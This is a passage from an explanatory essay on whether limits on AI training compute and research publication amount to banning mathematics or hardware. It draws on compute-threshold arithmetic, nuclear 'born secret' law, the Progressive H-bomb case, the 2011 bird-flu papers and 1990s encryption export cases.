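# The Objection That Limits on AI Compute and Publication Ban Hardware or Mathematics

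## What the objection says

Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would limit compute or publication. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, along with the chips that supply it. Publication means the release of research papers, software or finished AI models. Critics often object that both kinds of limit amount to a ban on hardware or mathematics. They argue that an AI system is software, and software is mathematics that a chip carries out, so a government that restricts AI systems also restricts software, mathematics and chips. Critics have made this argument against quite different laws and proposals.

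The best-known wording of the objection is a March 2024 post by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument that AI shouldn’t...*, quoted the post beside his earlier line that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism." Andreessen (2023) made the case at greater length in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, describing AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. His view now has some official weight, as he is a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the notice for *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a webcast by the Washington think tank CSIS.

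Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered Andreessen at a San Francisco conference on 20 November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked. He argued that neurons also fire and sum up calculations, and that by Andreessen's reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler either. Amodei had a side in the dispute, since Anthropic had backed a California AI bill that Andreessen's camp opposed.

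The reply is logically sound. If being mathematics exempted something from the law, governments could regulate nothing, because equations describe everything. But the reply doesn't defend any particular limit. A law requiring every laptop owner to apply for a permit would be absurd even if everyone agreed that brains are mathematics too.

One critic accepts the comparison with the brain but uses it to support the objection. *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, which a former regulatory lawyer wrote while California was debating its bill, argues that law deals with human intelligence at the level where harm happens, through criminal law or securities law, and never through a "National Synapse Committee". It says the law should treat AI the same way, punishing fraud or attacks and leaving linear algebra and chips alone. This is a better argument than the slogan, but one of the essay's own examples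 weakens it. The essay praises the federal rules on dangerous pathogens as well targeted, and those rules forbid people to *possess* Ebola virus or ricin, before anyone is harmed. So the author does accept limits on an input when it is close enough to the danger. People still disagree about how close a large quantity of computing is to the danger, which depends partly on the quantity.

### From multiplications to chips

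An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. The developer feeds in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the software then adjusts each weight slightly to improve later predictions. The product of training is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

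Nearly all the work is addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of them at the same time. The total FLOP for a training run is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP *per second*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP when it runs for a week.

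Anyone can estimate the total for a language model from two figures:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) as it passes through the model, and about four more when the software works backwards to find how each weight should change, which gives the six. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's own figure, which *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* quotes, is the same. The formula leaves out fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, but Heim and Koessler wrote that this was usually around 1% of the total at the time.

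A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 American executive order had one at 10^26, so Llama 3.1 falls between them. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is roughly 40% of its rated peak for this kind of work, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One chip would then need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is about 70 million H100-hours, or 7,900 years. A cluster of 16,000 H100s, about the number Meta used, would take six months.

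Those conversions are calculated rather than measured, and they depend on the assumed chip speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, at $1.80 per hour on an H100. At that rate, $70 million buys only 39 million hours, so they must have assumed a chip nearly twice as fast as those conversions do. At the slower speed, the same run would cost about $125 million. At either price, a hobbyist or a university laboratory with a handful of chips is far below the threshold.

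### Six claims inside one slogan

Andreessen's sentence combines several complaints, and the wider debate adds others. They need separate names because evidence that rebuts one may not affect another.

The *mathematics claim*, which is the slogan taken literally, is that AI is mathematics, so limiting one limits the other. This is true of a compute threshold only in a narrow sense. The threshold counts additions and multiplications, but it takes effect only when someone performs an immense number of them for a single model, and it leaves everyone free to study any theorem or algorithm. The claim applies more directly to a rule against publishing a new training method, because the material withheld may actually be mathematics.

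The *hardware claim* is that chips are general-purpose goods, so a limit on them affects everyone who computes. The history of graphics processors (GPUs) supports this. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) traces them back to video games and film animation; researchers began using them for neural networks only in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a computer to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two such cores and four GPUs. A chip with so many uses is hard to classify as an "AI chip". How much this matters depends on where the limit is set. A limit on single processors could affect millions of gamers, but a limit on clusters of ten thousand data-centre chips affects few.

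Chips are already subject to American export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to send a listed item abroad must check whether the destination, buyer and intended use mean it needs a licence. If so, it applies to BIS, which may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. A sale between two Americans inside the country normally needs no export licence, but the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Chris McGuire described to ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter and podcast, how the department used this power in 2026 to restrict access to AI models.

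The objection to limits on publication rests on the *speech claim*, which holds that code and research are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, American courts began to work out how far that protection extends to code. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraint, a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication rather than penalising it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government halt newspaper stories drawn from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, their hardest test, when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and has tailored the rule narrowly to that interest. A law that aims at something other than the message and burdens speech only incidentally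 faces a milder test, and ordinary economic regulation faces a very easy one.

The speech claim is much weaker against limits on hardware than against limits on papers or source code, because a cap on chip purchases looks like economic regulation. A critic could still argue that compute is needed for speech today as ink was for newspapers, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. Model weights are harder to classify than hardware or papers, since a developer can publish them as a file and also run them to perform tasks.

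The *measurement claim*, which does not depend on rights, is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Hooker, who argues this at length, writes that no policy with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 has ever come with an explanation for that number, and that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters. Better data and methods can substitute for compute, and a model can also gain ability after training if its operator lets it compute for longer on each question. *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* compares regulating AI by compute to policing wire fraud by the kilowatt-hours an office building uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and may stay under the threshold.

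Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute tracks a model's prediction error, error tracks ability, and ability tracks risk, but each relationship is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend using it because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and nobody can deliberately cut it without getting a weaker model, at least with the methods available when they wrote. Better measures, such as tests of what a model can do, come too late to decide which developers the law should watch during training. They therefore want thresholds to identify models for closer inspection but, with a few precautionary exceptions, not to determine what a developer must do about them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have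 consistently used the most training compute.

Hooker's examples don't refute that last point. BLOOM was two years old when Aya 23 outperformed it. A newer small model beating an older large one shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, which is a serious problem for a statute, but it doesn't show that the most capable model of any given year is small. The measurement claim is therefore strongest against a threshold that legislators never revise, or one that alone determines what the law forbids.

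The *competition claim* is about who ends up paying for regulation, and it has two versions. In the first, thresholds spread to small developers as computing gets cheaper. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* presents this as a dilemma in which a fixed threshold brings start-ups under the rule as prices fall, while a raised one misses newer, more efficient models with the same abilities as older, larger ones. In the second version, regulation shields the large companies that can afford it. Andreessen's essay argues this through an old story about alcohol prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers grew rich from it. He wrote that the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who want a government-protected cartel.

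Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They extrapolated from past growth in computing and from how developers had divided it between large and small models, and forecast 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above the higher one. If a rule instead covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year. But a dozen rich companies might produce a hundred models, so the price of a training run is a better guide to whether small firms could reach a threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years for AI chips. If that continued, their $70 million run would cost about $10 million after six years, which a well-funded start-up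 could afford.

The final part of the objection is the *futility claim*, that control cannot work because the knowledge is already public. Andreessen wrote that AI is unlike plutonium because math and code are "the easiest material in the world to come by". He argued that since free courses teach the methods and open-source versions are multiplying, real control would require a world government that watched every computer and sent agents to seize "rogue GPUs". He deliberately links futility to tyranny, arguing that any limit strong enough to work would be intolerable.

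The arithmetic above weakens part of this claim. A free course doesn't provide 70 million H100-hours, and frontier compute is scarce, closer to plutonium than to air. Public knowledge of methods defeats attempts to suppress them, but it does much less to defeat a limit on very large clusters. The claim is stronger once developers release weights, because nobody can recall the copies, and it may become stronger still if training can move out of big data centres. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes a hypothetical developer who splits a run among several sites so that each stays below the level at which the site's owner must identify its customers. The author acknowledges that this is technically hard and may never be possible in the form he describes.

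### Four kinds of measure

"Ban" is an imprecise word for what these rules do. A threshold only picks out models, and lawmakers can attach very different consequences to it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the European Act and the American order used their thresholds for different purposes.

The mildest consequence is reporting. Under the American order, a company that trained a model above 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the weights and share the results of its safety tests, but it could still train the model as planned. Conditions on development go further, because the company may proceed only if it meets certain requirements. The European Act mostly imposes conditions of this kind. Above its threshold, developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and keep the systems secure, as well as report incidents.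 Under licensing, the company may not proceed until the government gives permission, which it may refuse, as with an export licence. Under a prohibition, such as a treaty that forbade all training above a certain number of FLOP, the company could not get permission at all.

The mathematics and hardware claims are alarming mostly because they assume a prohibition, and they are much less alarming if a law only requires reporting. The measurement claim is also weaker if a wrong classification means filling in a form rather than cancelling a project. But a law's name doesn't determine whether it is a prohibition. A licence requirement is a prohibition if the agency refuses every application, and a safety condition that no developer knows how to meet also stops a training run.

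## Earlier limits on publishing science

In December 2024 Andreessen gave the objection a historical precedent in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said that he and his business partner Ben Horowitz had met senior Biden officials that May, and that he had argued nobody could restrict AI's mathematics because it was already public. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if they decided they needed to. "Entire branches of physics basically went dark and didn't proceed", he recalled them saying. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and they played a key part in his endorsement of Donald Trump. Weiss's outlet, The Free Press,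 published the interview as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* and disclosed that Andreessen and his wife had been small seed investors in the outlet.

Horowitz remembers a milder exchange. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he recalled telling a White House official that regulating AI models meant "outlawing math in some way". The official answered that the government could do that, since it had done so in the 1940s around nuclear physics, and that some of the material was still classified. Horowitz said he didn't know which material. The official's claim covers much less than entire branches of physics during the Cold War. Both accounts describe a power that officials believed they had, not a plan to use it.

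Nobody from the Biden side has publicly confirmed the remark, and no known document confirms it. But the best-known denials concern a different claim of Andreessen's, that officials wanted only two or three large AI companies, under close government control. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said of this claim, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing", as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He added that he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies where nobody proposed such a thing. Altman had an interest in the matter, since his company would have been one of the two or three.

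Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, heard a clip of the same claim in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), a New York Times podcast. He said he had met Andreessen once, they had talked about start-ups and competition, and the administration's record showed it wanted a competitive industry. He also pointed to its July 2024 report on models with public weights, which found no evidence yet to justify restricting them. That report is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to close off AI research, but it doesn't show what was said in a meeting two months earlier. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, answered "True" when the story resurfaced in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), but he had not served in the Biden White House.

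So the remark rests on the memories of two business partners. The history behind it is much easier to check.

### Secret from birth

The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, treated everything its scientists learned about atomic energy as "born classified". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, explains that officials gave little thought to the principles of secrecy until around the end of the war, when they had to decide what to release. One committee of project scientists made an early form of the futility claim. Its reasons for publishing a piece of information included that people outside the project already largely knew it, or that a competent scientist could work it out by theory or a minor experiment.

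Many former Manhattan Project scientists wanted more openness. In the months after Hiroshima, they lobbied publicly over how far security would limit nuclear research. Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes this as one of the first major attempts by American scientists to organise for political action. They got civilian control of atomic energy, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also created a broad new category of information called Restricted Data. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress was continuing the project's rigid controls.

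In the 1954 version of the Act, Restricted Data means "all data" on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The category excludes anything the government has declassified. The 1954 Act also let officials release whole classes of information, according to Wikipedia's *Born secret*.

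The phrase "born secret" comes from the words "all data". Normally, information becomes secret only if an official decides that it is and the government owns, produces or controls it. Restricted Data needs no such decision, so on a literal reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own at home has created a state secret. Thinking of the design isn't a crime, but it is a crime to communicate it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that communicating it will have that effect.

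Even so, most of physics stayed open. Relativity, quantum mechanics and the study of solids aren't on the list. Physicists completed the modern theory of electrons and light in the late 1940s and the Standard Model of particle physics in the 1960s and 1970s, and published both in ordinary journals. European governments founded the laboratory CERN in 1954 under a convention that requires it to publish its results. The Act did cover some basic measurements, such as how readily uranium nuclei absorb neutrons, but the United States released many of them for a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955.

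The closest match to Andreessen's story is controlled fusion, the effort to generate usable power from the reaction that drives the sun. American researchers worked on it in secret from 1951 until 1958, when the United States and Britain opened up their programmes. Secrecy around laser-driven fusion lasted longer, with large releases only in the early 1990s. Research continued inside government laboratories during the secrecy. Horowitz wonders whether classification explains why physics has made, as he sees it, startlingly little progress since the time of Einstein and von Neumann. He gives no example of a suppressed idea, and the Standard Model is a large counterexample to his claim of little progress.

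His stronger point is that the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied the design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American one. But that was a failure to keep spies out, so it is weak evidence about whether withholding publications slows down a country that has no spies inside the project.

The two Atomic Energy Acts are the only American statutes that classify information directly, and they cover only nuclear matters. The government can classify AI research that it pays for or controls. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can also order a private inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. But it has no general power to classify a training method that a company's researchers devised on their own, so officials would need a new law from Congress to apply the nuclear policy to AI. Drafters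 of a proposed AI treaty already cite "born secret" as a precedent for such a law.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

The government has asked a court to enforce the doctrine against a publisher only once. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" and asked it to check the technical details. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had worked out from public sources how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

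Judge Robert Warren halted publication the next day and on 26 March issued a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial. He gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). The government had argued that even public information could become restricted once somebody synthesised it. The physicist Hans Bethe had also testified in writing that the article described design concepts absent from the public literature. Warren agreed that some of its concepts, vital to the bomb, were not public, so he didn't have to rely on the government's argument about synthesis.

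He did think that assembling the facts mattered, however, because an author had to recognise which ones were relevant and fill the gaps with correct guesses. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, something few readers could have done.

Warren also accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because the work takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. He worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid blind alleys and get its bomb sooner. He recalled that a French team in the late 1930s had failed to take full account of how neutrons from one fission could set off more, an idea that looks elementary now, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. He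 added that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American one.

The presumption against prior restraint favoured the magazine, but in 1931 the Supreme Court had left a narrow exception for matters such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Warren placed the bomb article within that exception. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and threatened mainly embarrassment, and stressed that this time Congress had passed a specific statute. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe a cherished right but could be corrected by a later court.

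That last step is the weakest part of the opinion. Warren concluded that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, but he had said only that some unnamed country "could possibly" move faster through a long industrial project. If a small chance of annihilation always outweighs the freedom to publish, a judge could suppress nearly any paper on a technology that somebody credibly calls catastrophic. Some AI researchers describe their own field that way, so the same reasoning would apply to much of computer science.

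The order was fairly narrow. It covered the technical passages and left the magazine free to attack nuclear secrecy as harshly as it liked. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed construction details for that debate. Morland and his editor disagreed because they saw the details as evidence for their argument that if a freelance writer could find the secret, secrecy was giving the public a false sense of security.

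While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which another amateur, Charles Hansen, set out much of the same information. The government gave up after other newspapers had published the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November. The appeals court dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. A lawyer defending a ban on publishing AI research can therefore cite one trial judge's preliminary order, which no appeals court reviewed.

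The injunction delayed publication by about six months. It applied to only one magazine and could not stop someone else from working out the same information through patient library research. It is unknown whether the delay or the eventual publication affected the spread of hydrogen bombs. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested them, but no public evidence connects either programme to Morland's article.

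### The rule for ordinary research

In the early 1980s, American officials began to worry less about bomb secrets than about the Soviet Union buying and stealing Western electronics. They turned their attention to unclassified university research. In August 1982, the Defense Department intervened just before an optics conference in San Diego, and researchers withdrew around a hundred unclassified papers. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that universities accounted for very little of the damaging leakage. It recommended strict controls in a few narrow areas and openness elsewhere.

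Ronald Reagan adopted roughly that position in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government is to classify it. If it hasn't classified the work, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it, except as a statute provides. Officials therefore can't leave research unclassified and then pressure researchers to keep quiet about the sensitive parts.

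The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes product development and research that a company keeps to itself for commercial reasons. Condoleezza Rice, then George W. Bush's national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, when pressure for more secrecy was intense after the attacks of 11 September. Because the policy is a presidential directive, a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

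Today's export rules exclude published information and fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Unclassified technology or software generally falls outside the rules once somebody has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for instance in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. BIS has made exceptions to this, including for some encryption software. It defines fundamental research as research in "science, engineering, or mathematics" whose results people in the field ordinarily share, provided that the researchers haven't accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons.

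American export law explicitly excludes openly published mathematics from its controls, which weakens the claim that such limits ban mathematics. A professor who devises a better training algorithm may post it online, where anyone can read it, including Chinese laboratories, without asking for a licence. If a company keeps the same algorithm as a trade secret, the exclusion doesn't apply, and sending it to an engineer abroad could require a licence if the technology is on the control list.

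Protecting published research looks backwards if the goal is to keep an idea from a rival. It makes more sense as a limit on government, because officials then have no power to review papers before scientists release them. The protection has no bearing on the claim that compute limits ban hardware, since it applies to publications. It also doesn't cover much of the research that matters most to frontier AI, because that research now takes place inside companies that don't publish it, and the protection was written with universities in mind.

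### The bird-flu papers

Warren's opinion includes a forecast by the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged him to seek a settlement. The Federation suggested that another technology, such as recombinant DNA, might someday reveal means of destruction "that ought not be published". In 2011 two groups of virologists produced a case much like this.

Two research groups studied H5N1, a bird-flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam introduced mutations into the virus and then passed it repeatedly from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain. Virologists use ferrets because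 flu affects them much as it affects people. The US National Institutes of Health helped pay for both projects, and neither was classified. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request. The board could only advise, and under NSDD-189 officials had no ready way to enforce the request short of classifying research that was already finished, partly done abroad and known to many scientists. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

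The request was narrow but proved unworkable. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to know which mutations to look for, so the plan depended on giving the full papers only to selected people. Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, or for keeping the details from spreading once hundreds of people had them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

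The advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts at the end of March and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The new drafts made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the members had heard more about the value of the data for surveillance. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The pause gave the researchers time to correct an alarming misreading of their results, and the board changed its mind partly on evidence, so critics of publication limits are a little unfair when they treat the episode as a plain failure, as they often do. But the pause kept the methods secret for only a few extra months.

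The Dutch government went much further, telling Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to an American journal because it contained technology listed in the European Union's rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. He threatened to publish without a licence, then applied under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012. Like American law, European law exempts basic scientific research, but it requires that the work not aim mainly at a practical goal. The American definition depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish the results. A study of how bird flu might become a human pandemic easily meets the American definition but may not meet the European one, because preparing for a pandemic is a practical goal.

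Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch district court upheld it in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper. The speech claim is strongest in this case because the licence requirement was a prior restraint.

The American government eventually moved its controls to an earlier stage. In October 2014 it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of proposed projects before funding them. Scientists argued fiercely over which experiments the policy should cover. But when a funder declines to support an experiment, it doesn't have to restrict publication later, because there are no results to publish or leak.

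## Export controls on encryption software

Until 2000, Americans usually needed a government licence to send strong encryption software abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. The scrambling is a mathematical procedure that a programmer can write out in a few pages. The claim that limits ban mathematics fits this case better than most, because the government required licences for sending a mathematical method abroad.

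The United States controlled encryption exports to protect its ability to spy on foreign communications. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), advanced cryptography was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts those communications, until the 1970s. The State Department put encryption on its munitions list, alongside tanks and body armour. The council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for Congress, reports that senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to many foreign messages and wanted to delay that loss. Licensing also let them inspect new products and influence what companies built.

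### A threshold measured in bits

The controls applied only to exports, so Americans could use any encryption at home and import it freely. Looser rules covered software that only checked a user's identity or whether a file had been altered, and encryption built solely for banking. Most other encryption products needed a State Department licence for export. The department had no time limit for deciding and could refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review the refusal. It also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but were built so that a buyer could add it.

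In 1992 the US government and the Software Publishers Association agreed to make it easier to export mass-market software with encryption keys of 40 bits or fewer. These products moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list and usually needed only one review.

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. Adding a bit turns every old key into two new ones, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. An eavesdropper who simply tries every key therefore has twice as much work:

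time to try every key = 2^n ÷ keys tested per second

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys per second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 15 days, and on average the right one turns up halfway through. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values, so the same machine would need about 2,750 years to try them all.

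Each doubling of computer speed cancels out one bit of key length. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so if a fixed budget bought twice as much computing every 18 months, it would take 24 years for that budget to break the longer key as quickly as it could first break the shorter one. An attacker with more money, or with chips designed for the job, could do it much sooner. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for about $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key in days. The US government freed 56-bit products for export to most of the world the same year.

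The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Hooker makes a similar complaint about compute thresholds. Officials have to keep raising both kinds of threshold, but for different reasons. Faster computers made encryption below the 40-bit limit worthless to its buyers, whereas cheaper computing pushes more AI developers above a fixed compute threshold. The Council recommended allowing exports of 56-bit encryption and then raising the limit periodically, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor.

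### Code on paper

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting a program online was an export. Later that year, the Commerce Department issued rules that counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the person took precautions to keep foreigners from obtaining it.

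The same rules did not restrict printed text. Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995 and could sell it abroad. In 1997 PGP's makers exported a newer version as thousands of printed pages, which volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected until they had a working copy.

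Exempting printed code spared the government from censoring books, and it meant foreign readers had to do some work to turn the code into a working program. But if volunteers could do that work, a foreign intelligence service certainly could. Officials saw this problem, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

### Three lawsuits

The engineer Philip Karn tested the distinction between paper and disk with Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code for several encryption methods. In March 1994 the State Department told Karn that he could export the book, but it then told him that a disk containing the same code was a munition.

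Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the munitions list. He still had to consider the First Amendment, and he assumed without deciding that it protected the code. Because officials objected to what the disk let people do rather than to any idea on it, he applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule must lie within the government's powers, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

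Karn replied that the control was futile because foreigners could already get these algorithms from the internet and other sources. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it. That made the government's task very easy, since a judge can hardly tell whether a restriction is necessary without asking whether it works. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because responsibility for the controls had moved to the Commerce Department, and the trial court later ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code really differed.

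Daniel Bernstein had more success, at least for a few months. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short string of fixed length. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into an encryption system. Bernstein wanted to publish an academic paper containing the equations, source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three, so it was literally claiming the power to license the publication of mathematics. It withdrew its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

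The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She had "no doubt" that a licence requirement for publishing equations would face scrutiny as a prior restraint. The government argued that code was different because it could operate a computer. She answered that people write source code for other people to read, that a computer can't run it until somebody compiles it, and that speech keeps its protection even when it also has a function.

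Fletcher found three defects that made the licensing procedure unlawful. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which hardly limited their discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President. Applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. This reasoning left open whether a licence with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review would be lawful. Unlike in the *Progressive* case, the government didn't claim that publication would cause direct and immediate harm to national security.

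Fletcher also limited the opinion by writing that much software is surely not expressive and by expressing no view on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that even source code was mainly a tool. He argued that few people could read it and that most who wanted it only wanted to keep their messages secret. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

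This opinion stood for less than five months, though advocates often cite it as settled law. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. The larger panel never ruled, because the Commerce Department changed the rules in January 2000 and the case went back for reconsideration. In February 2000 the department told Bernstein that he could post his code. A trial judge had also ruled for him in 1996 and 1997, but those rulings don't bind other courts.

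The appeals decision that still stands came in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were on the control list. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it included controlled software. A trial judge held that the First Amendment didn't protect the code because it was essentially functional.

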